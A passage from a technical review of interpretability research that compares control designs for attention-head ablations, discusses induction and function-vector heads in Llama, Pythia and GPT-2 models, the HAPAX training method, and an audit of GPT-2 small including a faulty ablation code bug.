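The random heads can come from a different layer than the candidate head, so a large $z$ might partly reflect how sensitive the candidate's layer is to ablation. For comparison, Saldaña Ulloa also ablates the MLP in the candidate's layer. In Pythia-70M, this did more damage than ablating the head (2.158 versus 1.413).

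The four designs therefore exclude different explanations.

| Study | Comparison | Main explanation it excludes | Main explanation it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | The same number of heads from the same layers, usually one draw | Those layers are sensitive to losing any few heads | The candidates write larger outputs, or the draw was unusual |
| Manvi and Tajreen | Ten random sets with the same number of edges | Removing that many edges is harmful in itself | The chosen edges carry more attention |
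| Erramilli | One control for each head, from the same layer and key-value group | The layer, the shared keys and values, or output size is responsible | Another equally good control group would do more damage |
| Saldaña Ulloa | 24 random single heads | Most heads would have the same effect | The head's layer is unusually sensitive |

### How many draws a p-value needs

Suppose a researcher ablates $N$ random control groups, and $b$ of them have an effect at least as large as the candidate's. If the candidate were just another random group, the probability of it ranking this high would be

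$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1}$$

With $N$ random heads, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(N+1)$. For 24 heads this is 0.04, which Saldaña Ulloa reports for all three models where the candidate head stood out. The p-value would be 0.04 whether the candidate barely beat the strongest random head or had ten times its effect.

| Desired p-value | Draws needed if no control matches the candidate | Draws needed if one does |
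|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 199 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 1,999 |

Testing several models or heads requires more draws. To keep the chance of any false positive among eight models below 5%, a simple correction requires a p-value of 0.00625 for each model, which takes at least 159 draws. With 24 draws and no correction, about 0.3 of the eight models should reach 0.04 by chance, so three models is still more than expected. The 1,000 draws in an audit of GPT-2 small allow much smaller p-values.

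Close matching can limit the number of possible control groups. Pythia 1B has eight heads per layer, and Xu's three induction heads are one in layer 4 and two in layer 7. There are 7 ways to choose another head from layer 4 and 15 ways to choose two others from layer 7, so there are 105 possible control groups. Ablating all of them would be quick and would avoid the uncertainty of random sampling. The smallest possible p-value would be 1/106, or about 0.009.

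Manvi and Tajreen report p-values below $10^{-10}$ across 100 prompts, which show that the chosen edges reliably do more harm than random edges on those prompts. More prompts could lower the p-values further without making the random edges a better match for the chosen ones.

Xu usually relies on a single draw of matched random heads, for which the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. An appendix shows that this can be risky. In Pythia 1B, ablating one draw of random heads matched to the wider set of 11 raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight further draws gave accuracies between 0.65% and 28.30%, with a mean of 8.02%. The range was much narrower in OLMo 1B, from 0.75% to 1.95%, and intermediate in OLMoE, from 3.85% to 15.60%.

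The rise in Pythia 1B, which Xu could not explain, suggests that some combinations of heads normally keep the right answer from ranking first. If so, the intact model's 4% understates how much information it has about B. Xu recommends at least five draws when a control effect is large or has an unexpected sign, and considers one draw adequate when the effect is small. But a single result near the starting accuracy doesn't show how much others would vary. The draw that left Pythia 1B at 4.40% in the main experiment could have come from an equally broad distribution.

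### Testing a whole circuit

All these comparisons ask whether removing a circuit does harm. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, also test whether the circuit is enough by itself and whether it contains unnecessary parts. They set three strict standards:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit alone should be as likely to outscore the full model as the other way round.
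- **Independence.** After the circuit's removal, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relationship to those of the intact model.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a path added at random.

Of six published circuits, the two that researchers had built into models by hand passed all three tests, which were equivalence, independence and minimality. The induction circuit failed only the equivalence test. The indirect object circuit from GPT-2 small failed all three.

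The null hypothesis in each of these tests is that the circuit meets the standard. A circuit passes unless the data provide enough evidence against that hypothesis, so passing is easier with a small or noisy sample. The induction circuit passed the independence test because the test detected no remaining relationship, which is weaker than showing that none exists.

Shi and colleagues therefore add tests that a circuit passes only if the data support it. One compares how closely the candidate and a set of random circuits reproduce the model. The researcher chooses a share $q$, for example 90%, and starts from the assumption that the candidate beats fewer than that share of random circuits. Under this assumption, the probability that it beats all $n$ circuits in a random sample is below $q^n$. With $q = 0.9$, beating all of 29 random circuits is enough for a p-value below 0.05, because $0.9^{29}$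 is about 0.047.

This supports the claim that the candidate beats at least 90% of random circuits, but the difficulty of the test depends on how the researcher draws those circuits. A random circuit with no route from the earlier B to the output would be very easy to beat on an induction task, so Shi and colleagues vary the rule for drawing them. They conclude that the discovered circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random parts of the model.

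### Would the same circuit be selected again?

Even a well-matched control takes the list of candidate heads as given. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that the list is itself an estimate. In its notation,

$$C = \mathcal{A}\big(\{\hat S(e)\},\, \Lambda\big)$$

where $\hat S(e)$ is the estimated importance of component $e$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the rule for selecting components, and $\Lambda$ stands for settings such as a threshold. New prompts or a different way of corrupting them change the estimates, and a small change can move a component across the threshold. Researchers seldom report how stable the resulting circuit is.

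Xu's screen, for example, includes a head that scores 51 in the circuit but excludes one that scores 49. One could test whether this matters by repeating the whole selection on many new sets of prompts and counting how often each head appears. Heads that appear nearly every time would form a reliable core.

Xu has some evidence of stability. After more training on a different collection of web text, the 124-million-parameter model had the same five heads above the threshold. But the test prompts were also the same, so this shows that the heads kept their role, not that they would be selected using other prompts. Erramilli confirmed on fresh prompts that the eight chosen heads have a large effect, but this also doesn't show whether a second search would choose the same eight.

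## Llama models: literal copying against learning from examples

Even if the same induction heads turn up in every search, they may only copy. Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads drive in-context learning in general, but the term now mostly refers to few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives a few worked examples (shots) and the model applies the same rule to a new case. Experiments on Llama and similar models have given conflicting results on whether heads found using repeated random tokens matter for few-shot learning.

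### Learning arbitrary labels

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked each model's heads by prefix-matching score and ablated the top 1% or 3% (about 10 or 31 heads in Llama and 23 or 69 in InternLM).

The prompts listed sequences with made-up labels. In the repetition task, "V S V S" was labelled "Foo" and "D Y P A" was labelled "Bar". The recursion task used patterns like "V D D D", and the centre-embedding task used patterns like "X B V B X". In the word tasks, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". A prompt ending in "mango shark:" never included "mango monkey: Foo" as an example, so the model could not find the answer by matching the fruit. Without examples, accuracy on the two-label tasks was about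 50%.

An answer counted as correct if the model gave the right label a higher probability than any other label. With two single-token labels, this means that the right label's logit minus the wrong label's logit is positive. The researchers also balanced the labels across examples, so a head that copied all earlier labels equally could not produce the right answer by itself.

To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its mean over ordinary text. As controls, they ablated equal numbers of random heads from the same layers, as Xu did. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points. For the "blocked" columns, they kept the induction heads but prevented them from attending to certain tokens.

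| Model and task | Intact | 1% ablated | 1% blocked | 1% random | 3% ablated | 3% blocked | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3% | 31.6 | 26.0 | 5.4 | 39.8 | 32.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama, recursion | 91.5% | 23.6 | 22.8 | 5.0 | 38.6 | 32.6 | 6.9 |
| Llama, centre-embedding | 80.4% | 27.4 | 23.9 | 5.8 | 29.7 | 28.1 | 8.9 |
| Llama, words, 2 labels | 99.4% | 3.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 30.0 | 17.2 | 1.1 |
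| Llama, words, 4 labels | 78.3% | 23.1 | 18.5 | 1.8 | 37.5 | 33.1 | 6.9 |
| InternLM, repetition | 88.1% | 14.7 | 16.0 | 1.2 | 15.6 | 26.9 | 4.0 |
| InternLM, recursion | 88.5% | 18.2 | 18.6 | 1.4 | 21.0 | 31.4 | 3.4 |
| InternLM, centre-embedding | 75.3% | 15.2 | 16.8 | 1.0 | 15.1 | 21.0 | 4.6 |
| InternLM, words, 2 labels | 95.6% | 5.6 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 12.3 | −0.7 |
| InternLM, words, 4 labels | 77.3% | 9.4 | 11.9 | 0.5 | 36.0 | 39.9 | 4.2 |

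The prompts contained 20 examples for the four-label tasks and 10 for the others. Ablating 3% of heads left Llama close to chance on all three letter tasks, and ablating random heads always did much less damage.

Ablating a random 3% of heads also lowered Llama's score on the repetition task by 11.6 points. Another version of the experiment set outputs to zero and drew the random heads from any layer but the last. There, ablating the same number of random heads lowered the score by only 0.1 points, while ablating induction heads lowered it by 37.0. That control alone would suggest that induction accounted for almost the whole drop. The two versions also used different replacement values, so layer matching may not explain all of the difference between 11.6 and 0.1. In the layer-matched version, ablating induction heads still lowered the score by 28 points more than ablating random heads.

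### Blocking only the induction pattern

Ablating a head removes everything it does, so Crosbie and Shutova tested the induction pattern more directly by blocking each token from attending to tokens that had directly followed earlier tokens of the same category. In "grape rabbit: Foo, couch artist: Bar, mango shark:", for example, the last colon could not attend to "Foo" or "Bar", because each directly followed an earlier colon. In the word tasks, the block also stopped a fruit from attending to animals that had followed other fruits.

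Blocking the heads' attention to the induction pattern did nearly as much damage as ablating them in most tasks in Llama, and usually more in InternLM. Crosbie and Shutova take this as evidence that the heads depend on the pattern. Another possible reason is that a blocked head attends more to the remaining tokens, as in Manvi and Tajreen's edge ablations, and its output may be misleading. Blocking the same positions in random heads would show how much of the damage comes from this, but the published comparison doesn't include that control.

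The block also does not show whether the heads copy a label such as "Foo" or use it to identify the task, because both would require attention to the same tokens.

### Labels with and without meaning

Crosbie and Shutova then used real classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. They measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none, then how much of that improvement an ablation removed. For Llama on SUBJ, a test of whether a sentence expresses an opinion, the examples raised accuracy from 52.6% to 74.7%. With 1% of induction heads ablated, they raised it from 52.7% to 60.7%, so the ablation removed 64% of the improvement. Ablating the random heads removed 12%.

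Like any normalised effect, this percentage is unreliable when the denominator is small. On SST-2, the film-review task, the ablation removed 113% of the benefit, but the examples had added only 2.2 points, from 92.4% to 94.6%, because Llama could already do the task without them.

The more informative comparison changed only the labels. The researchers replaced meaningful labels such as "Positive" and "Negative" with "Foo" and "Bar", so the model had to learn from the examples what each label meant. The table shows the fall in ten-shot accuracy in percentage points.

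| Model and task | Ordinary labels, 1% induction | Ordinary labels, 1% random | Unrelated labels, 1% induction | Unrelated labels, 1% random | Unrelated labels, 3% induction | Unrelated labels, 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, film reviews | 2.1 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 1.0 | 23.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama, hate speech | 0.4 | 2.5 | 18.9 | 8.0 | 13.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama, opinions | 14.0 | 1.5 | 20.1 | 4.6 | 17.0 | 4.5 |
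| InternLM, hate speech | 1.0 | 0.5 | 14.2 | 5.8 | 13.9 | 6.1 |
| InternLM, inference | 3.6 | 0.7 | 18.4 | 2.4 | 20.3 | −1.5 |
| InternLM, opinions | 7.9 | 0.2 | 13.6 | 2.3 | 12.6 | 1.5 |

The same heads mattered much more when the labels had no meaning. Llama's score on film reviews fell eleven times as much, with the same reviews and number of examples, so it is unlikely that the ablation damaged the model's general ability to read reviews. There were exceptions, such as InternLM, whose score on film reviews with unrelated labels fell by only 0.7 points when 1% of induction heads were ablated.

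Induction heads, or heads that behave like them on random tokens, help these Llama models learn an arbitrary mapping from the prompt. They seem less important when the examples mainly identify a task the model already learned in training.

### Function-vector heads

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) described another kind of head that helps models use examples. Given a list of countries and their capitals, these heads produce a vector that represents the task "give the capital". When researchers add this function vector to the model's computation on a prompt without examples, the model often performs the task.

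In GPT-J, the heads with the largest effects attended mainly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would. But several of them did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. So attention to earlier answers does not distinguish induction heads from these other heads, and a test on random tokens will miss some heads that matter for learning from examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared both kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B. They gave each head an ordinary prefix-matching score and a function-vector score, which they computed in three steps:

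1. Average the head's output over many prompts for one task.
2. Take new prompts for that task and shuffle the answers among the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate it.
3. Insert the average output and measure how much it strengthens the model's prediction of the correct answer.

If inserting a head's average output for country–capital prompts makes the model favour "Cairo" after "Egypt", even when the capitals are shuffled, the head must carry useful information about the task. The average covers many countries, so it should contain little about any particular answer. Yin and Steinhardt repeated this test for many tasks and used other tasks to measure the effects of ablation.

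In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. The two scores were still related. The top function-vector heads were typically around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads were typically in the same range for function-vector score.

This affects ablations of many heads. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so a head at the 92nd percentile for induction ranks about 80th. Ablating the top 10% by induction score would remove it, even if it mainly carries a function vector.

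Yin and Steinhardt first ablated heads without correcting for this. Ablating function-vector heads had the largest effect on accuracy with ten examples, but ablating induction heads also had a larger effect than ablating random heads. As they ablated more heads, the effects for function-vector and induction heads became more similar, perhaps because the two sets increasingly overlapped.

They then repeated the ablations, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when ablating induction heads and the top 2% of induction heads when ablating function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads now lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. Zero ablation and a form of random replacement gave similar results to mean ablation.

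This control tests a narrower claim than the first ablation. It shows only that induction heads contribute little when the strongest function-vector heads are intact. Induction may still have a role, because a head may find the right example by prefix matching and then write information about the task. The control leaves such a head out of the ablation, so its contribution no longer counts towards induction.

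The exclusions are also incomplete. A head in the top 5% for induction but outside the top 2% can still be among the function-vector heads the researchers ablated. Some of the damage they attribute to function vectors may therefore come from induction-like behaviour.

### Metric, task or choice of heads

Yin and Steinhardt consider the metric the main reason their conclusion differs from earlier ones. When they used Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score instead of accuracy, they too found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference was smaller in larger models. In the same models, accuracy on worked examples depended more on function-vector heads. The two measures can disagree because a long passage contains many repeated names and phrases that a model can copy.

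A difference in metrics cannot explain the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured accuracy on worked examples. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier ablations removed heads with both functions. This may partly explain the conflict, but Crosbie and Shutova ablated at most the top 3% of heads. If Llama-3-8B resembles the models Yin and Steinhardt studied, most of its function-vector heads score too low on induction to be in that group. The overlap could explain the large drops in accuracy only if a few shared heads were especially important.

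The task probably matters more. Crosbie and Shutova found their largest effects when the model had to learn arbitrary labels and the answer was a token in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over 19 tasks, many of which come from function-vector research and depend on knowledge from training, such as word relations. Changing only the labels, from ordinary to unrelated ones, changed how much the same heads mattered, which supports this explanation.

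*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides further support. It used synthetic token sequences that the models had to learn from the prompt. Ablating all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Ablating the same number of random non-induction heads had little effect.

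A direct test would repeat the "Foo" and "Bar" experiments while leaving the top function-vector heads intact. If accuracy still fell to chance, the difference would be mainly due to the task. If it barely fell, the choice of heads would be the better explanation.

### Copying tokens and copying words

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues distinguished two kinds of copying. Token induction heads copy the next token, as in the standard definition. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, which may span several tokens.

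The researchers identified both kinds of heads by activation patching. The clean prompt repeated a sequence of random tokens, so the model could predict what came next. The corrupted prompt replaced the first copy with other random tokens. For token heads, the researchers patched one head at a time into the corrupted run and measured the rise in the probability of the next random token.

To test for concept heads, they ended each copy with a word such as "waxwing", which Llama splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They patched a head at the token before "w" and measured the probability of "ax" one position later. A head that copied only the next token would raise the probability of "w", so a rise for "ax" suggests that the head carried more of the word. As a check, they repeated the test with random sequences in place of words. The largest effects on the second random token were at most a third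 as large as those with words, so the heads were not simply copying two arbitrary tokens at once.

Before copying "windowpane", token heads attended to its first token, while concept heads attended to its last token, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word. Few heads scored highly for both kinds of copying.

The researchers then gave the models a list of ten words followed by the start of a second list. In the translation task, the second list contained English translations of the first. Other versions required synonyms, antonyms, or an exact copy of either English words or random tokens; they called copying random tokens nonsense copying. They ablated the top heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with the mean over ordinary documents. The table summarises the results for Llama 2 7B.

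| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense copying | fails | little change |
| Translation | little change | falls |
| Synonyms and antonyms | little change | falls |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |

The models could still copy English words after either ablation alone. This fits the proposed account, because a model can copy "window" either token by token or through its meaning. The account also predicts that performing both ablations together would prevent this copying.

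With 32 token heads ablated, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a passage it should have copied exactly. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and moved several phrases. Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as a single line with nearly the same meaning. A model whose general abilities were badly damaged would be unlikely to do either.

### Why two tasks make a better control

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. One injury impairs one ability and spares another, while a different injury does the reverse. Feucht and colleagues compare their results to deep dyslexia, in which a patient may read "canary" as "parrot" because they can still process the word's meaning but not its spelling.

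Either ablation alone would be weaker evidence than both together. If ablating token heads destroys nonsense copying and spares translation, nonsense copying may be the more fragile task, so that any general damage would affect it first. Ablating random heads as a control does not rule this out, because it may do less general damage than ablating token heads.

The second ablation does, at least if general damage varies only in amount. Let $d_1$ be the damage from ablating token heads and $d_2$ the damage from ablating concept heads. The loss on each task, $f_N$ for nonsense copying and $f_T$ for translation, can only grow as the damage grows. The results then require

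$$f_N(d_1) > f_N(d_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d_1 > d_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_T(d_2) > f_T(d_1) \;\Rightarrow\; d_2 > d_1$$

A difference in how fragile the tasks are, or in how much the two ablations disturb the model, cannot by itself produce the crossed result.

However, general damage may vary in kind as well as amount. Concept heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, while token heads are more scattered and more common in late layers. If any disturbance of the earlier layers harms word meanings and any disturbance of the later ones harms exact copying, the same pattern could appear without two kinds of induction head. Ablating random heads from the same layers and measuring the effect on both tasks would help to rule this out.

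The separation was weaker when every word was a single token, which suggests that token heads can help with translation when there is only one token to copy. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B, but ablating token heads in Pythia-6.9B gave less clear results.

The translation result is also hard to interpret because, in both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest function-vector score. Ablating that head may harm translation by removing either the word or the instruction to translate.

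Activation patching helped to separate these roles. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads on a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama 2 7B tended to give the Chinese word for "child", so the patch changed the word but not the output language. Patching function-vector heads had the opposite effect. When their outputs on a French-to-English prompt were inserted into a German-to-Russian one, the model kept the word but gave it in English. This second double dissociation distinguishes what the heads carry more precisely than the drops in performance under ablation do.

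### Training a model not to copy

All these ablations were done on fully trained models. Induction heads might contribute little to learning from examples by the end of training but still have been necessary for that ability to develop. Yin and Steinhardt found some support for this in Pythia models, where induction heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training.

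Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by intervening in training. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves a token out of the training loss if the same pair of tokens has already appeared in the context:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

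In "Harry Potter ... Harry Potter", the loss excludes the second "Potter" but includes the second "Harry", unless the same token came before "Harry" both times.

HAPAX training actively discourages induction, in addition to withholding the reward for it. If "Harry" returns and "Potter" follows again, that token doesn't count toward the loss, so the model gains nothing by predicting it. If "said" follows instead, the token counts, and a model that predicted "Potter" is penalized. The continuation seen earlier is therefore wrong on every token that counts. As one would expect, the model became worse at repeating natural text as training went on.

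The researchers trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with a billion parameters, on 41.7 billion tokens. HAPAX masked 31.7% of these tokens. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Twelve of the ordinary model's 128 heads exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Six of the HAPAX model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the logit of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model.

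The researchers trained a third model to test whether masking this many tokens would have the same effect regardless of which tokens were masked. They masked the same number per context at random. After 5,000 steps, accuracy on repeated random tokens was 93.7% for the ordinary model, 93.5% with random masking and 13.3% with HAPAX. This control is the training equivalent of ablating random heads, and it rules out the amount of masking as the cause of HAPAX's low accuracy. It ran for only 5,000 of the 19,900 steps, so it covers the period when induction normally appears but not the final results.

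They then tested 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing other countries and their capitals. The right answer could still appear among the five examples by chance, especially in tasks with few possible answers, so they ran each task twice, once with ordinary prompts and once without any examples that shared the right answer.

| Tasks | Ordinary prompts, ordinary model | Ordinary prompts, HAPAX | Answer excluded, ordinary model | Answer excluded, HAPAX |
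|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Average accuracy on ordinary prompts was almost the same. Accuracy held steady or improved on linguistic, knowledge and translation tasks, fell slightly on algorithmic tasks, and fell sharply only on sentence-level tasks. HAPAX also did worse than the ordinary model on nearly all tasks that could be solved by copying from the prompt, where the difference was significant.

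When the correct answer is excluded from the examples, copying any label from them is always wrong. If a task has only two labels, all five examples show the wrong one. Şahin and colleagues use the results on these prompts to show that some of the ordinary model's success came from copying labels, and the sentence-level tasks support this. But copying lowers a model's score here, just as it can raise the score on ordinary prompts, so HAPAX's lead does not prove that it learned the tasks better. Together, the two tests suggest that large reductions in copying left most of the other abilities in place.

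These abilities also appeared at about the same point in training in both models. Function-vector heads and concept heads still developed under HAPAX, and the function-vector heads still mattered for the tasks. This is evidence against the idea that strong induction heads must come first, but it does not rule that idea out, because the HAPAX model kept about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy on repeated random tokens.

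HAPAX also supports the explanation based on the metric. The in-context learning score improved suddenly in the ordinary model but worsened in the HAPAX model, even though both learned to use examples. When the researchers recalculated the score using only tokens that induction could not predict, the sudden improvement in the ordinary model disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly, because the original score had mostly measured copying.

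The main comparison used one training run per method. Two more runs, with different random starts and hardware, showed similar trends, as did a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models. Accuracy was low throughout, particularly for translation, where a result of 6.1% is weak evidence of what a more capable model would need.

A stricter variant also masked pairs of similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a leading space. It reduced accuracy on repeated random tokens by 89%. On ordinary prompts, the ordinary model did better on 17 of the 24 tasks with a significant difference. When the answer was excluded, the stricter variant did better on 16 of 26. But this variant masked 52.5% of the training tokens, including many unrelated to copying, so it may have done worse on ordinary prompts because it had less to learn from.

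## GPT-2 small audited: five heads that pass one control and fail another

The stricter version of HAPAX probably removed more than copying. Ablating a head can also impair other abilities, and a researcher who sees copying get worse may not notice the other damage. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang (2026) checked for this in GPT-2 small with fresh prompts, random heads, heads from the same layers and an unrelated task.

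### Separate prompts for choosing and testing

Each copying prompt lists four common English words, then a full stop, then the first three words again, as in "river stone cloud apple . river stone cloud". The correct next word is "apple". Every word is a single token. Huang generated 200 of these prompts and, before measuring any head, set aside half for testing.

On the other half, Huang zeroed each of the model's 144 heads in turn and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The five candidates were the heads whose zeroing caused the largest falls: 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0, where the first number is the layer.

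Like Erramilli's fresh prompts, the test half guards against heads chosen partly by luck. Luck played little part here, since the rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves correlated at 0.974. But both halves use the same template and the same pool of words, so the heads could still matter only for prompts of this form. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which examines heads that copy names, uses a harder test, with names and sentence templates that differ from those used to choose the heads.

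### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Huang began the audit with an existing piece of code that was supposed to ablate one head and did something else. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces a vector $z_h$ of 64 numbers. The layer joins these vectors into one list of 768 and multiplies it by a matrix, the output projection, before adding the result to the residual stream:

$$\text{output} = W_O\,[z_1; \dots; z_{12}] = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{(h)} z_h$$

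Here $W_O^{(h)}$ is the block of the matrix that applies to head $h$. The formula leaves out a constant term. The output also has 768 numbers, but they are no longer divided among the heads, because each head can contribute to all of them.

Removing a head requires setting its $z_h$ to zero before this multiplication. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) specifies the same operation for its ablations. The faulty code instead zeroed 64 entries of the output, which removes a small part of the contribution from all 12 heads.

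Suppose a layer has two heads and two output channels. Head 1 writes (3, 1) and head 2 writes (−2, 4), so the layer's output is (1, 5). Removing head 1 should leave (−2, 4). Zeroing the first channel leaves (0, 5), which still contains part of head 1's output and has lost part of head 2's.

The mistake is easy to miss because the code runs without an error and the model's predictions change. Huang compared the two methods on the prompts used to choose heads. Their effects had a correlation of only 0.057 across the 144 heads, and their top fives had no head in common. Two random sets of five would have no head in common 84% of the time, so the faulty method was about as good at finding important heads as choosing at random. The effects differed by 0.067 nats per head on average, which is more than twice the effect of a typical head. This difference is only about a sixth of the candidates'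 effect, although Huang calls the two comparable.

The faulty method may also produce convincing but misleading rankings of heads, because some channels matter far more than others. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, deleting channels 138 and 447 throughout GPT-2 small removed 57.5% of the induction gain and also did a lot of damage on ordinary text. Counting from zero, ablating head 2 of any layer with the faulty code would zero channel 138, and ablating head 6 would zero channel 447. Those heads could then look important because of the two channels' positions in the list. Testing on new prompts might not reveal the error, since losing the same channels would probably do similar damage there.

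A short automatic test is a better safeguard. Huang's code checks that the ablation zeroes the intended 64 numbers before the projection and changes no others, and that removing it restores the original output.

### Accuracy at the floor and near the ceiling

Huang's unrelated task was 200 sums such as "Q: 7+5=", with both numbers between 1 and 20. GPT-2 small got none of them right but got 99.5% of the copying prompts right.

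No ablation can reduce an accuracy of 0%. If Huang had measured accuracy, every head would have appeared harmless to arithmetic, and any head that reduced copying accuracy would have looked perfectly specific. (Huang's 95% confidence interval for arithmetic runs from 0% to 0%, but only because resampling 200 wrong answers always gives 0%. A true accuracy of 1% could easily produce the same result.)

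Accuracy near its ceiling can fall, but it may not reflect a substantial loss of confidence. The correct word's average log-probability was −0.83, or a probability of about 44%, which was enough to rank it first on nearly every prompt. A drop of 0.412 in log-probability, the candidates' average effect, would lower that probability to 29%, and the word might still rank first.

Log-probability therefore shows changes on both tasks. On arithmetic, it averaged −7.44, or a probability of about 1 in 1,700 for the correct answer. It is unclear what a change from such a low starting point means.

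### Passing the comparison with other heads

On the test prompts, ablating a candidate head reduced performance by 0.412 nats on average. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 sets of five heads from the whole model and 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the candidates. The average reductions were 0.029 nats for the random sets and 0.051 for the layer-matched ones. No set in either group reached 0.412, which gives $p = 1/1{,}001$, or about 0.001, the smallest value possible with 1,000 draws.

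Huang computed the controls from the 144 single-head results without running the model again. The 0.412 must therefore be the average of five separate ablations, and the effect of ablating all five heads together could be larger or smaller than the sum of their individual effects.

The comparison is also easier to pass than the p-value suggests. Huang chose the candidates because they did the most damage to copying, and the ranking hardly changed on new prompts, so almost any other five heads were bound to do less damage. The same would happen in a model where no head had anything to do with copying but some were more disruptive than others. The low p-value shows that the ranking is reproducible. It would be stronger evidence if Huang had chosen the heads by another criterion, such as their prefix-matching scores, because heads chosen that way could fail the comparison.

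Controls that resemble the candidate heads in more ways are harder to beat. *Copying Before Suppression* draws 200 control sets from the same layers as the candidates and matches them on measurable features. In one comparison, the candidates had an effect of 0.240 while the controls reached 0.250. The p-value of 0.015 implies that two of the 200 control sets had an effect at least as large as the candidates'.

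### Failing the comparison with arithmetic

Huang's specificity contrast is the damage to copying minus the damage to arithmetic. For the candidates it was 0.139 nats, and 77 of the 1,000 random sets had a contrast at least as large ($p = 0.078$). Huang had also committed in advance to doing one larger run, with 500 examples per task, and reporting it whatever the outcome. In that run, the candidates again damaged copying far more than the control heads did, but the contrast shrank to 0.056 nats ($p = 0.274$).

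The contrast implies that the candidates also harmed arithmetic considerably. The cost was

$$0.412 - 0.139 = 0.273 \text{ nats}$$

or about two-thirds of the cost to copying. The same subtraction gives the other arithmetic figures in the table, which includes Huang's repeat of the experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads.

| Average cost in nats | GPT-2 small, five candidates | GPT-2 small, random heads | DistilGPT2, five candidates | DistilGPT2, random heads |
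|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.412 | 0.029 | 0.586 | 0.080 |
| Arithmetic (implied) | 0.273 | 0.018 | 0.094 | 0.057 |
| Specificity contrast | 0.139 | 0.011 | 0.492 | 0.023 |

In GPT-2 small, ablating the five candidate heads hurt copying about 14 times as much as ablating random heads, and hurt arithmetic about 15 times as much. We would expect this if the heads matter to the model in general, and it is a bigger problem for the copying interpretation than a p-value just above 0.05.

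The heads may still have a special role in copying, even though the result was not significant. The contrast varied widely among the random sets, with the middle 90% between −0.130 and 0.163. The effect on copying alone varied only half as much, so most of the spread must come from the arithmetic task. Much of the spread probably reflects real differences between heads, which more prompts would not remove. A control task on which random heads had smaller and more uniform effects would make the test more sensitive.

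Huang also compared the contrast only with heads drawn at random from the whole model. Four of the five candidates are in the first two layers, where ablation may affect the two tasks differently than it does elsewhere. Comparing the contrast with the layer-matched sets would have been fairer, and Huang already had the numbers to do this.

### DistilGPT2 passes both

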